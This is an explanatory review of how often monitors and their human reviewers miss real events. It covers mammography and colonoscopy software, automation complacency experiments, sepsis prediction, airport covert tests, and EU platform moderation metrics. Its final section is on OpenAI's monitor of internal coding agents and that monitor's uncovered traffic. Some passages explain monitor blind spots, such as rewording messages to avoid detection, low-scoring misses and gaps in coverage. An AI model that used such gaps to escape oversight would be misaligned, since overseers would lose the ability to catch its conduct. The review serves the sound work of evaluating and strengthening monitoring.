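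In Moshina and colleagues' review, the software marked the right place in 16 of the 46 interval cancers (35%). In six of those, the radiologists saw nothing in hindsight that called for a recall, so a mark would probably have made little difference. The other ten (22%) are a more realistic upper limit on how many interval cancers the software might have prevented. The software marked five of the eight obvious tumours and missed the other three, as two radiologists had. Eight cases are too few for a percentage, but they show that people and software can both miss a visible tumour.

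### Women with earlier surgery

Software can work less well for one group of patients than its average results suggest. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 screening mammograms from an American hospital system where one radiologist reads each image and can see the software's marks. About a fifth of the women had had breast surgery or had a small clip in the breast from an earlier biopsy.

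| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in examinations scored intermediate or elevated | 151 of 164 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Cancers that the software marked in the right place | 142 of 164 (87%) | 17 of 21 (81%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Harmless examinations scored elevated | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Precision of an elevated score | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

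False alarms more than doubled, and some were marks on clips or on old scars that had not changed since earlier examinations. The detection rate looks the same, but each of the smaller groups had only about 20 cancers, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%. In the first row, a cancer also counts as detected if the software gave the examination a high enough score for the wrong reason. The second row uses a stricter measure, and its figures for women with surgery or clips are slightly lower, although that could be chance. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that, because the software places at most two marks on each view of the breast, a scar and a clip could use up both and leave none for a tumour.

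The study also tracked 18 interval cancers. The software had marked the tumour in only three of them, and the radiologists, who could see the marks, had not recalled those women. Three of 18 is a smaller share than the 16 of 46 that Moshina and colleagues report, but the two figures are not comparable. The Norwegian radiologists had read the images without software, whereas at the American hospitals any tumour that a mark helped a radiologist find was not counted as an interval cancer. Doctors had also found half of the 18 by MRI, in women at high risk, and some of those tumours may never have been visible on the mammogram.

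The software did not score some examinations. Ambinder and colleagues excluded 2,871 of 27,298 mammograms (10.5%) for missing data, mainly the software's output. The program in Hovda and colleagues' study could process only examinations with exactly four images. Studies seldom report such failures of coverage. Of the seven studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, only one mentioned technical failures, and it had found none.

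### Screening abstracts for literature reviews

Researchers reviewing the literature on a question often have to judge from hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts which papers might be relevant. As in breast screening, two people commonly judge each one independently. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) compared people's decisions with those of language models on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews, then looked for the cause of each disagreement.

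Many of the models' misses had causes that could recur. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, the models rejected several papers whose abstracts discussed the subject without using words such as "participation" or "contribution". One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. Another model often gave the right reasoning but the wrong verdict, apparently because the exclusion rule contained a "not". Mäntylä and colleagues could fix one such problem by having the model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code.

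People missed different papers from the ones the models missed. In a review about time pressure, both human readers overlooked a study with time pressure as a main subject, and both models included it. The readers changed their minds when they read the models' reasons. This happened with only a few papers, but the interval cancers that software scored high follow the same pattern.

The rule for combining the models' verdicts mattered more than either kind of miss. From one set of 445 papers, a person chose 33. Requiring all three models to agree gave 43. Accepting any paper selected by either of two models would have given 228, mostly because one model counted almost any mention of industry as a match.

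The abstracts are a weaker test than the mammograms because they have no equivalent of an interval cancer. Human verdicts are treated as correct, so a relevant paper that both people and models reject is never found, and a model that correctly disagrees with the people is marked wrong unless somebody checks again. In two of the six reviews, a single person supplied the verdicts used for the comparison. Relevant papers were also far more common than cancers, making up at least 6% of the total in every review. Most of the models were small and cheap, and they are now well behind the best.

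In both fields, people and software miss partly different things, but wherever researchers have been able to count the shared misses, they have found more than they would expect if the misses were independent. The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to other monitors. Mammograms have a standard format, and tumours do not change in response to the software, whereas a person sending messages can reword them to avoid detection. The human side of the comparison is also unusually strong, since radiologists are specialists who spend about a minute on each woman's images. A chat service with ten million conversations a day has no such readers to compare its monitor with, and without the monitor nearly all of those conversations would go unchecked.

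## Experiments on people who work with a monitor

Many operators count on a person to catch what the monitor misses. She can only do that if she keeps examining the inputs it clears. If she relies on the monitor too much, she may even miss more than she would alone, as the formula from Strigini and colleagues showed. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check less because the monitor is usually right, and they first measured it in flight simulators.

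### Gauges and other work

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs to do at once on a computer screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that checked four gauges. A gauge went wrong 16 times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually the program detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. Participants knew the program was not fully reliable, but the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

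For one group, the program caught a constant share of faults, either 14 in 16 or 9 in 16. For the other group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People in the second group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while those in the first group caught far fewer. When the experimenters shut the program off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but never matched the second group. Both groups had done equally well at checking the gauges by hand during practice.

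Parasuraman and colleagues think people form an early opinion of a program that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. In the group whose program was consistent, it made no clear difference whether the program caught 14 of 16 faults or only 9, though few people were tested at each level. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, describes a later experiment in which people caught fewer of a program's failures the more reliable it was.

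The effect appeared only when people had other jobs to do as well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people. With all three jobs to do, people supervising the consistent program fell behind after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only job, they caught the program's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency in this simulator therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness. A reviewer with a queue of flagged items must also decide how much attention to give the items the monitor cleared.

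In a similar study that Gawron describes, people who were also steering and managing fuel caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they checked the engines by hand, but less than 40% when a program did the checking. Pilots caught less than 60%. Gawron also found research with the opposite result, in which fifteen professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft missed some failures in the part of the steering they did by hand but none in the part the autopilot controlled. A possible explanation Gawron cites for the conflicting results is that doing a job by hand helps people notice failures if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues.

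### Nearly perfect software

Few operators would install a monitor that misses two faults in every 16. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The software made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of the participants noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm.

Trust in the software fell among people who noticed a failure and rose among those who did not. The rise was reasonable, since to those people the software had seemed to work for 40 minutes without an error. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is reliable, since she may be confident only because she has overlooked its mistakes.

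The experiment had one failure of each kind, so the miss may simply have been harder to see than the false alarm. Misses should also be harder to catch in general, because a false alarm directs a person to one thing she must decide about, and checking it will usually reveal the mistake. After a miss, the display looks as it would if nothing had happened, so she can catch it only if she is examining the cleared inputs herself and looks at the right one at the right time.

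Pilots have the same difficulty with autopilots. In a 1968 simulator experiment that Gawron describes, they overlooked 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. A caution light helped, but such a light can signal a monitor's misses only if another system detects them. Tan et al. point out that gradual decline is even harder to notice, because operators have to infer it from occasional errors while they work.

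People also become less likely to notice a single failure as a session goes on. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. This happened when people did several tasks at once or one simple task, but not when they did one complex task.

A good monitor also makes the reviewer's search harder by removing most of the real events from the items she still has to check. If 1% of inputs are real events and the monitor flags 90% of those, only about 0.1% of the cleared items are real events. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect, so even a reviewer who doesn't trust the monitor might miss more of the real events among the items it has cleared.

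### Software as the first reader

Breast screening offers a more realistic test. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a commercial program or one of five radiologists. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks, could accept, dismiss or add to them, and made the final decision. All four of these second readers went through all 220 women. Counting each breast separately, that makes 1,760 observations, and the same tumour can appear in up to four of them. This is what happened in the 368 observations of a breast with cancer:

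| | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 303 | 13 | 316 |
| First reader missed it | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 323 | 45 | 368 |

The second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked, for a net gain of seven. The software was the first reader in all 13 of those cases, so the radiologists never dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked.

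Second readers also missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. First readers missed about 14% of all cancers. If second readers had independently missed the same share, they would have missed about seven of the 52. The excess could mean that the same tumours are hard for everyone to detect, or that second readers looked less carefully at breasts without marks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every second reader saw the first reader's marks.

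Sossavi and colleagues set the program's threshold so that it detected about as many cancers as the average radiologist, roughly 84%. At that threshold it wrongly marked 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. After the second reading, the detection rate was 85.2% when the software read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The 13 dismissals are enough to account for that gap, since the detection rate with software first would have been about 92% if the second readers had accepted those marks.

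In half of the readings, the second readers knew whether the first reader was the software or a colleague. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. These figures combine both kinds of first reader, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing that it was the software. They also don't show that radiologists became better at finding missed cancers, because about nine in ten corrections in the whole study removed a false alarm. Seven of the 13 dismissed cancers came from readings in which the radiologist knew who had read first.

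The radiologists were more sceptical of the software than of each other. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the software, mainly because the radiologists rejected more of its false alarms. This scepticism may also have led them to miss the 13 cancers.

Unlike in normal screening, more than a third of the women had cancer, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. If they had judged ordinary patients in the same way, they would have recalled 17% to 21% of them, compared with about 3% in Norwegian screening. Second readers who expect almost everyone to be healthy might add fewer marks, and so find fewer of the first reader's misses.

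### Wrong advice

Other experiments have found that people trust software far too much. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions did not come from actual software, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the drop in a clinic may be a different size.

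A smaller study in the same review comes closest to testing whether a person catches what the monitor misses. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without software. On the cancers the software missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The cases were chosen to include many software errors, and ten readers is very few.

If the drop were typical, the harm would depend on how many cancers the software fails to flag. With software that flags 90% of cancers, readers would miss about 3 more cancers in every 100, and the flags would have to help them find at least that many more among the other 90 to make up for it. With software that flags only 60%, readers would miss about 13 more in every 100, which would be much harder to make up.

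In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from software or from a human expert. Warnings and training do not reliably prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, mentions a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult a language model on six written cases. Those whose model gave advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

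Radiologists deferred to the software in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment but were sceptical of it in Sossavi and colleagues', perhaps because of their recent experience. The first group began with ten correct suggestions in a row, while the second received a summary of the program's typical errors and then saw it mark more than a quarter of healthy breasts.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on software for long enough might also get worse at the job without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at centres that had introduced such software. In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before it was introduced and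 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI software. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

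| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse after they stopped using the software than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

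Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Detection may therefore drop while people switch between working with and without software, and recover later. One possible reason for the drop is that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when the software is on. The Norwegian result is weaker than one would expect from 5,013 colonoscopies, because three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase, and the measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm.

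Detection software might even be useful for training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with it did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

### Too many false alarms

Alert fatigue works in the opposite direction from complacency. People who face many false alarms begin to dismiss flags, including true ones. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, name false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. They add that designers often set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

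The low-prevalence effect suggests how this could happen even to a diligent reviewer. The share of her flags that are dangerous is the monitor's precision, which is 0.9% in the example of the chat service. Tools were about that rare in the 2005 search experiment when people missed 30% of them. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would dismiss 27 of the 90 dangerous conversations that the monitor flags each day, and only 63 of the original 100 would reach someone who could act. Judging a conversation is a different task from searching a picture, so the 30% is only an illustration.

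There is less direct evidence than the popularity of the term suggests. Sossavi and colleagues name overload from false alarms as one possible cause of the 13 dismissals, along with faint tumours and badly fitting marks, but they did not vary the number of false alarms. Some doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study found the software's sound disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, found that neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to agree that reviewing the software's false alarms took more time than the tool was worth. That difference could be due to chance, and opinions about a tool don't show how many true flags its users dismiss.

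False alarms may also do some good. Gawron describes an experiment in which 39 maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship. False alarms made the students slower to solve problems but also led them to check the automated systems more often, which complacent people fail to do.

### When the combination helps

Still, people often do better with software than without it. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of colonoscopies with software and 40.4% without. The MASAI trial also found more cancers with software. In both cases the software marks a spot that a specialist can check at a glance, and a specialist doing a colonoscopy has to look at the whole bowel anyway to steer the camera.

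Doing better than the person alone is a lower standard than doing better than both the person and the software alone. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the software alone was correct for 74.0% of breasts and the radiologists who read first for 84.5%. Software followed by a radiologist was correct for 80.8%, between the two. In a trial with 50 physicians, also in Sánchez's review, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could not make full use of GPT-4, perhaps because checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one.

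Software can err often and still help people on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw the software's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they would break even with software that was right 26% of the time. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the software was wrong, so they would need software that was right 42% of the time. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of soldiers searching for vehicles, found that the break-even point also depends on the task and on whether the software's errors are misses or false alarms. Trust and workload changed much less than performance did, so people may not realise when an aid is making them worse.

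The software's design can also affect how people perform. In a second experiment with maritime students, one aid required them to enter readings from the faulty systems, while another produced a diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, students who had entered the readings themselves also worked through problems in a more orderly way. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends showing how confident the software is, as do Sossavi and colleagues, but neither tested whether this helps.

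The order in which people judge a case and see the software's verdict probably matters too. The people who interpreted X-rays gave an answer before they saw the verdict, and wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the suggestion while they were deciding, and wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 37 to 60 points. Order may explain only part of this gap, because the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the task and how they measured accuracy. Sossavi and colleagues always put the person second, so their results can't show whether order matters.

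There is still a good argument for having the person read first. If she has already finished, the software's failure to flag something cannot make her search less carefully, and her first answer remains on record if she changes her mind. But she has to read everything, which removes most of the labor savings that make software attractive. This is practical in breast screening, but the chat service could do it for only a small sample of its conversations.

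## Operating records and audits of deployed monitors

The operator of a running monitor has a record of every flag and the reviewer's decision on it. If the reviewers judge correctly, the chat service can calculate its monitor's precision from those records, but not the detection rate, because the log doesn't distinguish the 10 dangerous conversations that the monitor clears each day from the other 9.99 million it clears.

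To count its misses, the service needs evidence other than the flags. It could read a random sample of the cleared conversations, or plant dangerous ones and see whether the monitor flags them. It could wait for outcomes such as an arrest or a hospital admission and look up the earlier conversations. Or it could compare the flags with reports from people who learned of the same events independently.

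### Random samples

A random sample gives every miss the same chance of being selected, even a miss of a kind that nobody has thought of. None of the other methods does this, but random sampling requires a lot of reading when misses are rare. If one day's cleared conversations include 10 misses and the service reads a random fraction f of those conversations, the chance that the sample contains none of the misses is about (1 − f)^10. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the service has to read 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, of the conversations.

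| What the service reads | Conversations | Reviewers needed for the day | Chance of finding a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small random sample | 10,000 | 42 | 1% |
| A random 26% of cleared conversations | 2.6 million | about 10,800 | 95% |
| Half of the 100,000 highest-scored cleared conversations | 50,000 | 208 | 97% |

The last row assumes that five of the ten misses scored only a little below the threshold and are therefore among the 100,000 highest-scored cleared conversations. The chance that a random half of those conversations contains at least one of the five misses is 1 − 0.5^5. To estimate recall more cheaply, Jia and co-authors (2023) recommend a more general version of this method, in which reviewers read a different share of the items at each level of the classifier's score.

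The other five misses have low scores, so the service could read all of the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations without finding any of them. It would then have to read about 4.5 million of the remaining 9.9 million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Blind spots tend to be among the low-scoring conversations, so an operator who checks only the high scores will find mostly the misses that a lower threshold would have caught, and may wrongly conclude that the threshold is the only problem.

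A monitor can also have a low detection rate even when reviewers find no misses in a sample. If they read 10,000 cleared conversations and find nothing dangerous, then at 95% confidence up to about 3 in 10,000 cleared conversations could still be dangerous. With 10 million cleared a day, that would be up to 3,000 misses a day. If the monitor caught 90 a day, its detection rate could be as low as about 3%.

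The service could spread the reading over a year. Together, 34 reviewers reading about 8,200 conversations a day would get through 3 million, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss if the miss rate stayed the same. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require finding about 100, which would mean reading about 100 million conversations. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless conversation in 10,000 dangerous, a sample of 2.6 million will produce about 260 false alarms and fewer than three real misses, so someone has to check every conversation they flag.

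Sampling works much better when the target is common, as it often is in legal document review. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document among hundreds of thousands, and software often does the first sort. Lawyers can then run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software set aside. Suppose the software sets aside 440,000 of 500,000 documents, and lawyers find 45,000 relevant ones among the other 60,000. They then sample 3,000 of the discards and find that 30, or 1%, are relevant. This implies that about 4,400 of all the discards are relevant, which puts recall at 91%, plus or minus about three points. A sample of 3,000 conversations wouldn't work for the chat service, because only one in a million of its cleared items is a miss.

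### Planted cases at airports

Planting cases avoids the problem of rarity because the tester decides how many there are. If the service planted 400 dangerous conversations and the monitor flagged 360, the service would know the detection rate for conversations of that kind to within about three percentage points. Whether the result applies to other kinds depends on how realistic and varied the planted conversations are. In Mahmud's tests of chip designs, language models missed real bugs about three times as often as artificial ones.

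One way airports test their screening is by planting fake threats with software, a method called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. This is easy enough to do all the time, but it tests only the person at the screen. The weapon is added to an image the scanner has already made, so the test can't show whether the scanner displays a certain explosive poorly or whether a passenger could carry it through in a pocket.

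In a covert test, an investigator tries to get a prohibited item through the checkpoint, which tests the scanner, the screener and the search procedure together. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, gives a 95% failure rate for American checkpoints in a 2015 investigation. In September 2015, The Washington Times (2015) reported the results of covert tests at eight airports but did not say when the tests took place. Investigators attributed the failures to technology, human error and the procedures of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) quote an unnamed source who said that checkpoints had failed more than half the time in the latest tests and that 80% was "in the ballpark".

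The official documents give no rates. DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office that ran the 2017 tests, reports in its public summary only that it found vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. GAO (2019), the audit agency of the US Congress, omitted the results of TSA's own covert tests from its public report because TSA considers them classified or sensitive. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office told Congress that it had run four covert tests since 2014 and that its conclusions agreed with those of TSA's internal testing. This is some reassurance that the failures were real, but outsiders can't check that agreement.

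IFSEC Global calls the change from 95% to the 2017 figure a dramatic improvement. That conclusion would be fair if the two rounds of tests were equally difficult and large enough, but the public accounts don't show whether they were. According to GAO, TSA also found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015, so the tests need checking too.

A covert-test failure rate does not measure the share of weapons that ordinary passengers carry through, because investigators may hide things better than most passengers do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of 30% for radiologists and as high as 95% for baggage screeners, as if the two were comparable. If the 95% comes from a covert test, it may include cases in which the scanner or the procedure failed and the screener had nothing to see.

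### Later outcomes in hospitals

Hospitals can often find out later whether a monitor was right, because the patient is still in their care. The best-studied example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that scores every patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

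In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors gave antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the cases it caught, so most of its correct alerts probably added little.

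Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. In the outside tests cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* concludes that Epic's prediction tools in general did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in the company's own.

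Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It performed better than the first version in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

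To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before they met the criteria for sepsis. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
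| Share of all sepsis cases flagged, if the model caught none of those left out | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get a very different miss rate. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores before blood count results are available. For a hospital, these patients are still a gap in the model's coverage, and they made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

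The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The 60% detection rate and 13% precision in the Michigan test are calculated with each hospital visit as one case. If each score counts separately, and is correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, the same threshold gives a detection rate of 25% and a precision of 2%. Counting by visit suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while counting by score suits a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert.

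A later outcome is useful only if somebody records it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Their count of misses therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis neither the model nor the doctors recognised, and these are probably the most dangerous misses.

An alert can also look correct because it prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, since those orders help to classify the patient as a sepsis case in the records. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the second version arrived and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the first.

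Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version at nine hospitals around Boston without showing doctors the scores. The software scored patients during 198,494 visits. They then counted sepsis cases by three standard definitions and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366. At one threshold, the model flagged 82.4% of the 5,832 and missed about 1,030, while 11.4% of its flags were correct. Two hospitals with the same software and similar patients could report quite different numbers of misses just by choosing different definitions.

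Some of the model's success in the silent test may also depend on information that exists because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. But a measure that gives more weight to precision improved under the same restriction, so the evidence is mixed.

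Outcomes are harder to use for a chat service. A dangerous conversation may lead to harm months later or in another country, and nobody may ever connect the two. If no harm follows a conversation the monitor cleared, the service can't tell whether the monitor was right or the person changed their mind.

### Error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Jia and co-authors argue that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when violations are rare, and they interpret the law as asking for precision and recall. The chat service, for example, would have higher literal accuracy with a monitor that flagged nothing.

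The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has a field for recall "for automatically removed content". Recall is the detection rate, the share of violating posts that a monitor catches, so it can't be calculated from removed posts alone. A platform that tried would get 100%, however many violating posts it had left up. Platforms must explain their method, so a careful platform could still sample the posts it left up and report a meaningful figure. The miss rate appears only in a list of eight indicators that platforms may choose to describe.

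Platforms had to publish their first harmonised transparency reports under the DSA by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) cites as one benefit that people can now compare how many moderation decisions each platform makes about scams or the protection of minors. The number for scams can rise because a platform catches more of them or because it has more of them. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether a system is accurate. He thinks figures for precision and recall are more likely to come from closer scrutiny of the largest platforms than from routine reports.

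Publicized error rates mostly measure false alarms. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as correct. The 97.6% is precision, the share of decisions that were correct, which doesn't show how much violating content the systems missed. Systems that removed 1,000 posts, 976 of them correctly, would have a detection rate of 98% if they missed 20 violating posts and 9% if they missed 10,000. The 93.8% doesn't establish the detection rate either, because "all violating content" can include only the content that TikTok found.

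Meta's figure has the same limitation. PPC Land reports an "automation overturn rate" of 7.47% on both Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and takes it as a sign of consistent accuracy. The rate measures how often Meta reversed its automated decisions, so it leaves out posts that the software never acted on. The exact match between the two services is also odd. The figure may combine them, since Meta says in its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it could not always provide data for Facebook alone.

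Appeals also reveal mainly false alarms, because people are most likely to appeal when a platform removes their own post. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, since people who think the platform was right have little reason to appeal.

X has people check the accuracy of a new automated system before launch, then watches for sudden changes in how much it flags and in how often users complain or win appeals. Such changes could reveal a monitor that has broken down. But a blind spot present from launch would not change how much the system flags, and people whose harmful posts stay up don't complain.

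A more promising part of the template is for a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of all views that went to illegal or prohibited content. A platform can estimate this by drawing a random sample of views and having reviewers judge what people saw. The sample includes posts that the monitor cleared, and widely seen posts are more likely to be in it. The measure gets worse when the monitor misses more, which none of the other published figures reliably does, although it isn't a detection rate.

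The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly external audit of their compliance with the DSA. Two of them, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, were due to publish their first audit reports in 2025 but had not done so by that December, according to KPMG (2026). Even a published audit might reveal little about misses unless the auditors examined posts that the monitor cleared.

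### Independent reports

Users find some of the misses. Anyone in the EU can report a post as illegal, and a valid report identifies a miss if the monitor had examined the post and cleared it. If the platform leaves the post up, the person can complain, and the template has a field for restrictions that a platform imposes only after such a complaint. The person can also go to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre accepts cases about content left up as well as content taken down.

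User reports tend to reveal harm that somebody sees and objects to, such as a public threat, but they rarely reveal harm that everyone present wants to keep quiet, such as two people trading abusive images in private messages. A platform that measured its monitor only against user reports would know very little about such hidden harm.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. The monitor used the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end, and passed suspicious sessions to people. In five months it examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered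 an alert of the highest severity.

The monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups and could amount to tens of thousands of sessions. The 99.9% figure does not measure how well the monitor detected problems in the traffic it covered.

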